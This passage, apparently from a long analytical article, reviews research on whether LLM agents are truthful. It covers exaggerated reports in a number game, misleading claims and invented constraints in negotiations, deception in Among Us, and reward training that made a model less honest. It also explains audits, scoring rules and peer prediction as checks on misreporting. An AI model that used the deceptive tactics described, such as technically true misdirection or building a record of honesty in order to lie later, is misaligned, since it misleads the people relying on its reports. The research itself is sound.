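A receiver who always believes the exaggerated reports still does better than one in the most informative equilibrium. The believing receiver is never off by more than 0.12, while the receiver in equilibrium may have to choose 0.63 when the number is 0.99. This is true only because the bias is small. If it were above about a third, believing the reports would be worse than ignoring them, but the study didn't test biases that large.

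The second row is better for both players than the equilibrium, but it isn't stable, because a sender that expected the receiver to subtract 0.12 would add 0.24. The models had no chance to learn this, because each call was a single message and the researchers fitted the decoder afterwards to whatever pattern the messages showed. Against such a decoder, the sender's average loss is the receiver's loss plus $b^2$, so vague messages only make the sender worse off. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do when vagueness benefits the sender.

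### A decoder that misread the messages

In an additional test, the prompt gave each model the number of intervals in the most informative equilibrium, but not their boundaries. Some messages then gave a label such as "Interval 7", others a range such as 0.51 to 0.74, and others a single number. The original decoder took the first number in each message and fitted one straight line to all of them, so it put the label 7 and the boundary 0.51 on the same scale.

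At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated intervals from the exact seven-interval equilibrium in 80% of its messages. The original decoder gave these messages a score of 0.17, which would mean they told the receiver very little. The corrected decoder handles each format separately, using the midpoint of a stated range, a fitted line for single numbers, and the average true number for each label. With this decoder, the score rose to 0.54, close to the equilibrium's 0.53.

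The researchers also compared the stated ranges with the correct ones directly, without a decoder. Depending on the bias, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct range in 84% to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20% to 64%, and the four models from the original plan almost never did. So some models could produce the equilibrium when given a hint, but none adopted it without one. Following the hint raised the sender's loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias.

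The correction doesn't affect the figure of 0.82, because nearly all the messages in the main test were bare numbers, which the original method decoded correctly. But a different decoder, which represented each message by its general meaning, couldn't recover the value of a number and scored the same messages as little better than babbling. The accuracy of an informativeness score therefore depends on how well the decoder can interpret the messages.

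### Haggling over a hidden price

Honesty is harder to score in negotiations than when a sender has to send one number, because negotiators can more easily avoid the subject. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of agents haggle over goods such as rice and soap. The buyer has a maximum price and the seller a minimum. In each of up to six rounds, both send a message and a price, and they trade at the midpoint once the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's.

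In some games, one agent knew both agents' limits, while the other knew only its own limit and the range of possible values for its opponent's. GPT-5.2 then rated how honest the informed agent had been about its own limit. A score of 0 means the agent lied outright, 1 means it made misleading but technically true claims, 2 means it withheld information without lying, and 3 or 4 means it was open about its limit.

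All five models averaged between 1.01 and 1.26. A score of 1 describes an agent like the scout that truthfully praises only the near half of the bridge. Because the scores are ratings, they don't measure how often the models made false statements. Miceli-Barone and colleagues say that outright lies were rare, although in one game a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed its minimum price was about a dollar higher than it really was.

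GPT-5.5 was one of the models that told receivers nearly everything in the number game. In this study it scored 1.13 as an informed seller and 1.26 as an informed buyer, so a model's openness in one setting is evidently a poor guide to what it will do in another.

Misleading the other side didn't help the informed agents, either. In theory, the informed agent should capture most of the gains from trade, but the uninformed agent captured most of them. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, uninformed buyers took 70% of the gains and uninformed sellers 68%. The informed agents tended to concede towards the ambitious prices their uninformed opponents asked for.

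The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward based only on its own gains from trade. Its honesty score fell by 0.35 when trained as a buyer and by as much as 0.72 when trained as a seller. The researchers did not reward deception directly, just as Blumenkamp and Prorok did not reward their self-interested agent for misreporting. In one version, the trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's maximum, so the buyer lost money by trading.

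A matching reward wouldn't remove this incentive. A seller whose real minimum is $1.29 can say "I won't go below $1.80" and then sell at $1.95, keeping its word but misleading the buyer about its minimum.

### False facts and false final offers in the same negotiations

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, come closer to counting the two kinds of claim side by side. Nine models negotiated supply contracts in which the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low, but the seller didn't. When demand is high, the buyer has a reason to pretend it is low, because the seller could otherwise ask for more of the profit.

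Buyers seldom misrepresented their demand outright. According to a language model's classification of their messages, buyers with high demand claimed to have low demand in 4.0% of their turns, and buyers with low demand claimed to have high demand in 1.4%. Both types withheld their level of demand in about 47% of turns and stated it truthfully in about half.

When the classifier could also read the buyers' private reasoning, it labelled 13.8% of the high-demand buyers' turns as attempts to pose as low-demand buyers. The seller sees only the messages, so it would probably miss many of these attempts. Across both types of buyer, the most capable models made such attempts in 11.1% of turns and the least capable in 4.5%.

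Liang and Xu also compared what buyers and sellers said with what they reasoned in private, over 13,023 turns.

| Mismatch | What the claim is about | Share of turns |
|---|---|---|
| Appealing to fairness while reasoning only from self-interest | The agent's motives | 56.5% |
| Hiding or understating expected profit | A private fact | 14.1% |
| Claiming a constraint that doesn't exist | A private fact | 9.4% |
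| Calling an offer final while planning to continue | The agent's next move | 0.7% |

Invented constraints were about 13 times as common as false final offers. A reward for matching words to actions would apply only to the final offers, so it would miss nearly all the deception in this table.

The table doesn't show that agents are more honest about their plans than about facts. The percentages are shares of all turns, so the rate of false "final" offers may be low because the agents hardly ever called an offer final. A fair comparison would need the share of "final" offers that were false and the share of claimed constraints that were false. The figures for hidden profit also include silence, which isn't a false statement. Claude Haiku 4.5 assigned the labels and no people checked them, so Liang and Xu treat them as exploratory.

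### Players with hidden roles

Social deduction games seem an obvious place to look for lies about facts, since some players have to hide who they are. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of Among Us between copies of Llama 3.2. A few players are impostors who secretly kill the others. The survivors meet to discuss what they saw and vote on whom to eject. An impostor knows where it was when the victim died, and the others need that information.

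Another language model, Gemini, classified 91.2% of the deceptive statements as equivocation (vague or evasive language), 2.2% as falsehoods and 0.7% as concealment. The rest were unclassifiable. In a sample of 50 statements, Gemini agreed with human judgements 86% of the time.

The 2.2% figure is a share of deceptive statements, not the rate at which impostors lied. It is also low partly because the agents rarely asserted anything, so they had few chances to state something false. About 98% of what they said was a suggestion or request, such as a proposal to check a certain room. Only 1.7% of the impostors' statements asserted something as true.

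Other studies of such games don't measure lying. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, analysed 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Werewolf, in which a few players are secretly wolves. Wolves used more words expressing certainty, and more expressing uncertainty, than villagers did. But the researchers didn't check whether any statement was true, and they warn that their findings describe how players with different roles talk.

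False reports can do a lot of damage even if they are rare. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), agents each saw part of a story and had to work out together what had happened. False testimony raised the share of votes for a wrong answer by 44 percentage points. Discussion led more of the honest groups to a majority for the truth, but in deceived groups it mostly turned uncertainty into a majority for the wrong answer. The study did not measure how often senders misreport.

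### One model, two kinds of claim

The number game and the April study of promises, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, both tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both also tested Llama-3.3-70B, the model that Hasani Balyani and colleagues excluded. In the promise study, Claude departed from its announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, the same as the average for all nine models. In the number game, the pooled figures imply that at least 95% of Claude's reports at a bias of 0.01 were too high by almost exactly the bias.

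| | Promise study | Number game |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the claim | Claude's next action | A number that only Claude saw |
| Who wrote the claim | The experimenters | Claude |
| What makes it false | Claude takes any other action | The report differs from the number, even by 0.01 |
| Share false | 56.6% | At least 95% |

These results don't show that Claude is less truthful about the world than about its intentions. An error of 0.01 in the number game hardly affects a receiver, but a departure in the promise study can ruin a fishing lake. If the number game counted only errors above 0.05 as false, almost all of Claude's reports at this bias would count as truthful. Claude also hadn't chosen the announcements it departed from in the promise study.

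How often Claude departed from its announcement also depended heavily on the game. In groups of three, it did so in 33% of scenarios in the Diner's Dilemma and 100% in the El Farol Bar. A different selection of games could have raised or lowered its average substantially, and a different set of biases could have done the same to the results for its reports about numbers.

The incentives differed too. In the promise games, Claude could often earn more by taking a different action from the one it had announced, and it could calculate the gain from the rules. In the number game, the prompt stated exactly how far Claude's interests diverged from the receiver's, but Claude gained nothing by exaggerating to a decoder that had learned its habit of doing so.

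A fair comparison would have the same model send messages about its intentions and about facts only it can see, in a single game where both kinds of lie are equally profitable. Serra-Garcia and colleagues tested both kinds of message in one game with people, in separate treatments, but in their main comparison honesty about the return cost the sender much more than honesty about the action.

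## Ways to make reports about the world truthful

A matching reward depends on whether the scout's announcement matches its next move, not on the condition of the bridge. To make the scout's reports truthful, a designer has to compare them with the bridge itself or with something that depends on its condition.

### Audits and fines

A penalty for misreporting keeps the scout truthful if it is larger than 3, the scout's gain from a lie at a rotten bridge. If an auditor inspects the bridge after a share $c$ of the scout's reports and fines the scout $F$ for each false report, a lie costs $cF$ on average, so the condition becomes

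$$cF>3$$

An auditor who checks one report in ten needs a fine above 30, and one who checks one in a hundred needs a fine above 300. Rare checks take less work, but they are effective only if the scout can pay the larger fine. If the scout can lose at most 20, the auditor has to check more than 15% of its reports.

Fines also punish honest mistakes. With a fine of 40 and checks on a tenth of reports, a scout that misjudges one bridge in twenty pays an average of 0.2 per report for errors it can't help. It may prefer to say nothing if the rules allow it.

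Sometimes an auditor can only compare a report with the sender's own standard. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) gives the example of a financial analyst who justifies a price target with a proprietary valuation model. Readers can't see the model, and the analyst may have chosen its specification. Similarly, a scout that pays a fine only for contradicting its own inspection form can choose what to write on the form.

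In Bertomeu's model, the sender is penalized for departing from a private standard. Even a small penalty allows equilibria in which reports reveal the state almost completely, but senders inflate their reports more as they approach full revelation, so the reports are informative without being literally true. Stricter enforcement can also make reports repeat the standard's errors.

### Scoring a stated probability

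If the condition of the bridge will become known later, the designer can ask the scout for a probability and score it then. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score.

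The Brier score is the squared error of the forecast, as *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) defines it. Let $Y$ be 1 if the bridge turns out to be safe and 0 if it doesn't. A scout that states the probability $r$ pays a penalty of $(Y-r)^2$. If it really believes the probability is $p$, it expects to pay

$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2=(r-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The scout's report doesn't affect the last term, and the term before it is zero only when $r=p$. A scout that thinks the bridge is 60% likely to be safe expects a penalty of 0.24 if it reports 60% and 0.33 if it reports 90%.

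The squaring matters because if the penalty were the plain distance between $Y$ and $r$, the same scout's expected penalty would be $0.6-0.2r$. The scout would minimize it by reporting $r=1$, which claims that the bridge is certainly safe.

The scout's other interests can still outweigh the score. Suppose its partner believes the stated probability and crosses if that probability is at least two-thirds, the partner's break-even point. A scout that believes 60% can get its partner to cross by saying two-thirds. This raises the scout's expected penalty by $(2/3-3/5)^2$, or 1/225, but earns it 3. The designer would have to multiply the score by more than 675 to keep this scout honest.

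Stopping a scout that believes 65% from rounding up would take a multiplier above 10,800. However large the multiplier, a scout close enough to the threshold gains by rounding up. The lies that a large multiplier fails to deter are at least the less harmful ones, since the partner loses only 0.1 on average by crossing at a true probability of 65%, compared with 4 at a bridge that is certainly rotten.

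Prediction markets, in which traders' bets produce a forecast, have the same problem when someone will use the forecast to make a decision. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2011), in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, studied a trader who has a stake in that decision. If everyone knows about the stake, in many cases there is an equilibrium in which the market still reveals all the traders' information, because the trader makes a costly move to win the others' trust. If the others are unsure whether the stake exists, the traders can't establish trust when the possible stake is large enough.

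A scout can also improve its score by changing the bridge. If it thinks the bridge is equally likely to be safe or rotten, an honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.25. If it saws through a beam and forecasts a zero probability that the bridge is safe, its penalty is 0. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) finds that strictly proper scoring rules alone don't deter this kind of manipulation, and describes a simple class of rules that deters it in a model with audits.

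### Two scouts and no answer key

Sometimes nobody ever learns the state, but two agents have seen it. Peer prediction scores each agent's report against the other's.

Suppose two scouts with poor eyesight look at the bridge separately. Half of all bridges are sound. A scout sees a sound bridge as sound 85% of the time, but also sees a rotten one as sound 45% of the time. (The percentages come from a worked example about product reviews by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*.)

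Rewarding the scouts for agreeing would not make them honest. A scout that sees rot may be mistaken, and there is still a 54% chance that the other scout saw a sound bridge, so it is more likely to agree with the other scout if it says "sound".

Miller and colleagues instead turn each report into a forecast of the other report. A central program forecasts a 71% chance that the second scout will say "sound" if the first says "sound", and a 54% chance if the first says "rotten". After the second scout reports, the program scores the forecast with a strictly proper rule and gives the first scout that score.

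A scout that saw rot believes the figure is 54%. If it reports honestly, the program uses that figure, and the scout's expected penalty under the Brier score is about 0.249. If it says "sound", the program uses 71% and the expected penalty rises to 0.280. So if the second scout is honest, the first does best to be honest too. It doesn't need to calculate any of this, as long as it trusts the program to do so.

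The difference is 0.031, while persuading the partner to cross is worth 3. If one scout's report decides whether the partner crosses, the designer has to multiply the score by about 97. Miller and colleagues show that such scaling can in principle outweigh a conflict of interest of any fixed size.

Honesty isn't the only equilibrium, though. If the second scout says "sound" whatever it sees, the first does best to say "sound" every time. Each then loses about 0.08 per bridge, compared with 0.22 when both are honest. They get a better score by giving the program no information, and their partner may cross as well.

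Miller and colleagues suggest several defences against collusion. With at least three agents, the program can make them fund each other's scores so that they can't all gain from the scoring at once, though the scouts could still all gain from the crossing. The program can also choose which reports to compare only after receiving them. If the reports look suspicious, an outside expert can audit the product.

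Other schemes remove the reward for saying the same thing every time. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* studies one that gives an agent 1 point if its report matches the other agent's report on the current task, and takes 1 point away if it matches the other agent's report on the previous task. Scouts that always say "sound" match both times and get 0. Honest scouts with the eyesight described above average 0.08 points, because they agree 62.5% of the time about the same bridge and 54.5% of the time about different ones. Scouts that both report the opposite of what they see also average 0.08.

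Agents that learn from their rewards may not become honest, even if they have "no regret", meaning that in the long run no fixed strategy would have earned them more on average. The paper proves that two agents can satisfy this condition while following a prearranged sequence of reports that ignores what they see. It also identifies a family of learning methods that works better for two agents whose yes-or-no observations are sufficiently correlated. With these methods, the agents converge to either both reporting what they see or both reporting the opposite.

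Peer prediction closely resembles a matching reward in form. In an example from *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019), hospitals label medical images, and each receives a payment equal to the mutual information between its labels and another hospital's. Speaker consistency uses the same formula, but with the sender's own action in place of the other hospital's labels. Because the sender controls its own action, it can raise its speaker consistency without looking at the bridge, but it would have to look to raise the mutual information between its reports and those of an honest second witness.

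In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used peer prediction to train language models. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less truthful. Then they generated answers from four copies of a model, one of them instructed to deceive, and scored each answer by how much it helped a separate, smaller model predict the other copies' answers. Training on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers restored most of the lost accuracy, although the smaller model had only 135 million parameters and did not have the correct answers. This worked better than asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly.

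Qiu and colleagues attribute the small model's success to its limited knowledge. A capable model can often work out the answer alone, but a weak one has to rely on the others' answers. A misleading answer therefore reduces the accuracy of the weak model's predictions more and gets a lower score.

Collusion remained a problem. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter model making the predictions, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half the participants were deceptive. A smaller predictor was less vulnerable to this. The correlation between scores and accuracy also varied widely by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

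All the models in these tests saw the same questions. But in the original bridge example, only the scout sees the bridge, so a designer who wants to use peer prediction must send a second scout.

### Rebuilding the observation from the message

In a simulation, the training program has access to what the scout saw and can use it directly in training. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky (2020), in *Emergent Communication with World Models*, train a second network, the decoder, to reconstruct what the speaker saw from the speaker's message. The training loss includes the squared difference between the reconstruction and the speaker's observation, plus a term that encourages the speaker to use a variety of symbols.

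In the bridge example, the decoder would read the scout's symbol and output a number from 0 (rotten) to 1 (safe). If four bridges in five are safe and the scout always sends the same symbol, the decoder's best output is 0.8 and its average squared error is 0.16. If the scout uses one symbol for safe bridges and another for rotten ones, the decoder can learn to reduce this error to zero.

In Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky's game, the speaker sees a whole map with a forked path and a flag at the end of one branch. The listener sees only one pixel in each direction and has time for only one branch, so without communication it finds the flag about half the time. In the simplest version, where the listener just guesses the flag's location, speakers trained without the reconstruction loss didn't develop a useful code. Performance dropped sharply when the flag was farther away.

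Reconstruction makes messages informative but does not determine their literal meaning. If the scout always says the opposite of the truth, the decoder learns to reverse the scout's messages, and the reconstruction error is still zero. But a partner that takes the messages literally will cross only rotten bridges.

A designer can fix what messages mean by training the decoder on truthful messages and then freezing it. Blumenkamp and Prorok used a similar network to detect false messages. If a frozen decoder reads "safe" as 1, a scout that says "safe" at a rotten bridge gets an error of 1. Weighting this error by more than 3 would make the penalty larger than the gain from lying.

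The reconstruction loss therefore checks every report against the recorded state, but only during training. If the scout later keeps learning from its own rewards in a place where nobody records the state, lying will again increase its reward.

In the flag game, the speaker has no reason to mislead the listener because they share a reward. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky state that their listener's method of interpreting messages assumes a trustworthy speaker.

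### Making it worthwhile to listen

Another approach is information design, in which the sender chooses how often to send each message in each state. The sender's choice must leave the receiver at least as well off following a message as doing something else, which economists call an obedience constraint.

*Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) builds versions of these constraints into a sender's training. In one test, a standard example, a professor writes recommendation letters to an employer. One student in three is strong. The employer gets 1 for hiring a strong student and −1 for hiring a weak one, while the professor gets 1 for every student hired.

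If the professor recommends only strong students, the professor and the employer each average 1/3 per student. The professor can do better by also recommending half of the weak ones. Two-thirds of all students then have a recommendation, and half of those are strong, so the employer just breaks even by hiring them. The professor now averages 2/3 and the employer 0.

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced letters that the employer ignored, which was the worst outcome for both the professor and the employer. Adding the obedience constraints produced the professor's best scheme, in which some letters are misleading. An earlier method, which adjusts the sender using feedback from the receiver's learning, produced honest letters.

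So the constraints make the sender useful enough to follow, but not honest. They would have no effect in the original bridge example, because the partner does better by always crossing than by staying, even if the scout lies about every rotten bridge.

If only half of all bridges are safe, the constraint does limit the lies. Suppose the scout says "safe" at every sound bridge and at a share $\lambda$ of rotten ones. By following its reports, the partner averages

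$$0.5\times2-0.5\times4\lambda=1-2\lambda$$

This has to be at least 0, so the scout can lie at no more than half of the rotten bridges. If the designer requires the partner to gain at least $\epsilon$, the limit falls to $(1-\epsilon)/2$, and with a margin of 1 the scout can't lie at all. Lin and colleagues also added a margin to their constraints and found that the professor became more honest as they increased the margin and the weight on the constraints.

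The honesty score is the difference between how often the professor sends a given symbol for strong students and for weak ones. In some training runs symbol 1 came to mean a strong student, and in others a weak one, so the score measures how informative the symbols are, not whether they are literally true.

The sender also has to stick to its scheme. If its partner believes its reports, a scout would rather say "safe" at every rotten bridge than at half of them. A designer can hold the sender to the scheme during training. After that, concern for its reputation might keep the sender to it, but Lin and colleagues point out that this requires receivers to pass on what they have learned about the sender. Otherwise the sender can claim to follow one scheme and use another.

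### Checks the receiver pays for

The partner could also inspect the bridge. Suppose four in five bridges are safe, an inspection costs the partner 0.2, and a scout caught lying pays a fine of 27. An inspection helps the partner only when the scout has said "safe" and the bridge is rotten, in which case it prevents a loss of 4.

The scout would always lie if the partner never inspected, but the partner would have no reason to inspect if the scout never lied. In equilibrium, the partner inspects after 10% of "safe" reports and the scout lies at about 21% of rotten bridges.

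Raising the fine does not make this scout more honest. With a fine of 57, the partner inspects only 5% of the time, and the scout lies as often as before. How often the scout lies depends on what an inspection costs the partner, because the partner stops inspecting when lies are too rare to justify that cost. An independent auditor who checks a fixed share of reports avoids this problem.

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested language models in a game of this kind, called MixTalk. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and wants the receiver to overestimate some of them. Tools can check half of the facts, but each check reduces the receiver's payoff and the number of checks is limited. Each claim slightly reduces the sender's payoff, and the sender is penalized if a check contradicts the claim.

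Five models played each other in both roles, with 90 games per pairing. The table shows the results for the games with 12 facts. The three middle columns weight facts by how much they matter to the sender, and false claims are also weighted by how far they are from the truth.

| Model | Facts left out | False claims that a tool could check | False claims that no tool could check | Payoff as sender | Payoff as receiver |
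|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 | −0.20 |

Three of the five models misstated facts more often when no tool could check them. Lying didn't earn them much, since GPT-4.1-mini made almost no false claims and earned only 0.06 less as a sender than Kimi, the best. Kimi's approach also worked less well in the games with 24 facts, where receivers caught its false claims more often.

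GPT-4.1-mini did much worse as a receiver because it spent so much on checks that its average payoff was negative. Its final estimates were about as accurate as the other models'. Mahmud and colleagues later gave Grok advice based on how often the most successful receivers checked each kind of claim. In the larger games, the advice cut Grok's spending on checks by almost a fifth without making its estimates less accurate.

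They also had Grok as sender play GPT-5-mini as receiver under two other sets of rules. When the receiver had no tools, Grok's false claims increased sharply. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about every fact that Grok mentioned, Grok mostly stopped making false claims and left out unfavourable facts instead. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under this second rule and least accurate without tools. (The version without tools also removed the cost of making claims, so the lack of checks may not explain the whole increase.)

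### Separate records for promises and reports

A receiver that can't check a report can still look at the sender's past behavior. The receiver should keep separate records of whether the sender did what it announced and whether its reports were correct.

Suppose half of all bridges are safe, and the scout always moves as it announced but reports every bridge as safe. A partner who trusts these reports because the scout moves as announced crosses every time and averages 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 4 = −1 per round. A partner who ignores the reports stays at home and gets 0. With truthful reports, the partner would average 1.

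Kept announcements are sometimes evidence that a scout's reports are true. Suppose half of all scouts are honest about everything, while the rest lie about bridges and keep only half of their announcements. After a scout has kept five announcements in a row, the odds that it is honest are 32 to 1. Now suppose a designer adds a matching reward large enough to make every scout keep every announcement. Both kinds of scout are then equally likely to keep five in a row, so the odds stay even. The reward makes announcements more reliable, but because it does so for every scout, kept announcements no longer provide evidence about reports.

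A scout can have a record of correct reports without being truthful, because one that always says "safe" is right at every sound bridge. To tell it from a truthful scout, the partner has to look at what it said when the bridge was rotten.

There is little evidence that people or models trust a sender's reports more because it has kept its promises. Mahmud and colleagues note that a receiver who confirms one fact may change its mind about others it hasn't checked. This can be reasonable, since a car with a good service history probably has fewer hidden faults, but that inference rests on a fact about the car, not on the seller's record of keeping promises. The trust ratings in Shi and colleagues' games can't settle the question, because the agents had no private facts to report. A direct test would vary how often a sender did what it had announced and measure how much receivers then believed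 its reports about something they couldn't see.

A record of truthful reports can mislead too. In "A Theory of Credibility" (1985), the economist Joel Sobel considered a receiver who doesn't know whether the sender is a friend or an enemy. An enemy may tell the truth for a while so that the receiver will believe a lie later, when it is worth more.

If a bridge is safe half the time and a crossing is usually worth 3 to the scout, the scout earns an average of 1.5 per round by telling the truth when its partner believes its reports, and nothing when its partner doesn't. If the scout expects a crossing to be worth 30 one day, it has good reason to report truthfully until then and lie that day.

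To build this kind of credibility, the scout has to give up 3 each time it honestly reports a rotten bridge. It can give up much less to build a record of keeping its announcements, and under a matching reward it earns a bonus for each announcement it keeps. If its partner keeps a single record for both, the scout can use the reputation it gained from keeping announcements to send its partner across a rotten bridge.
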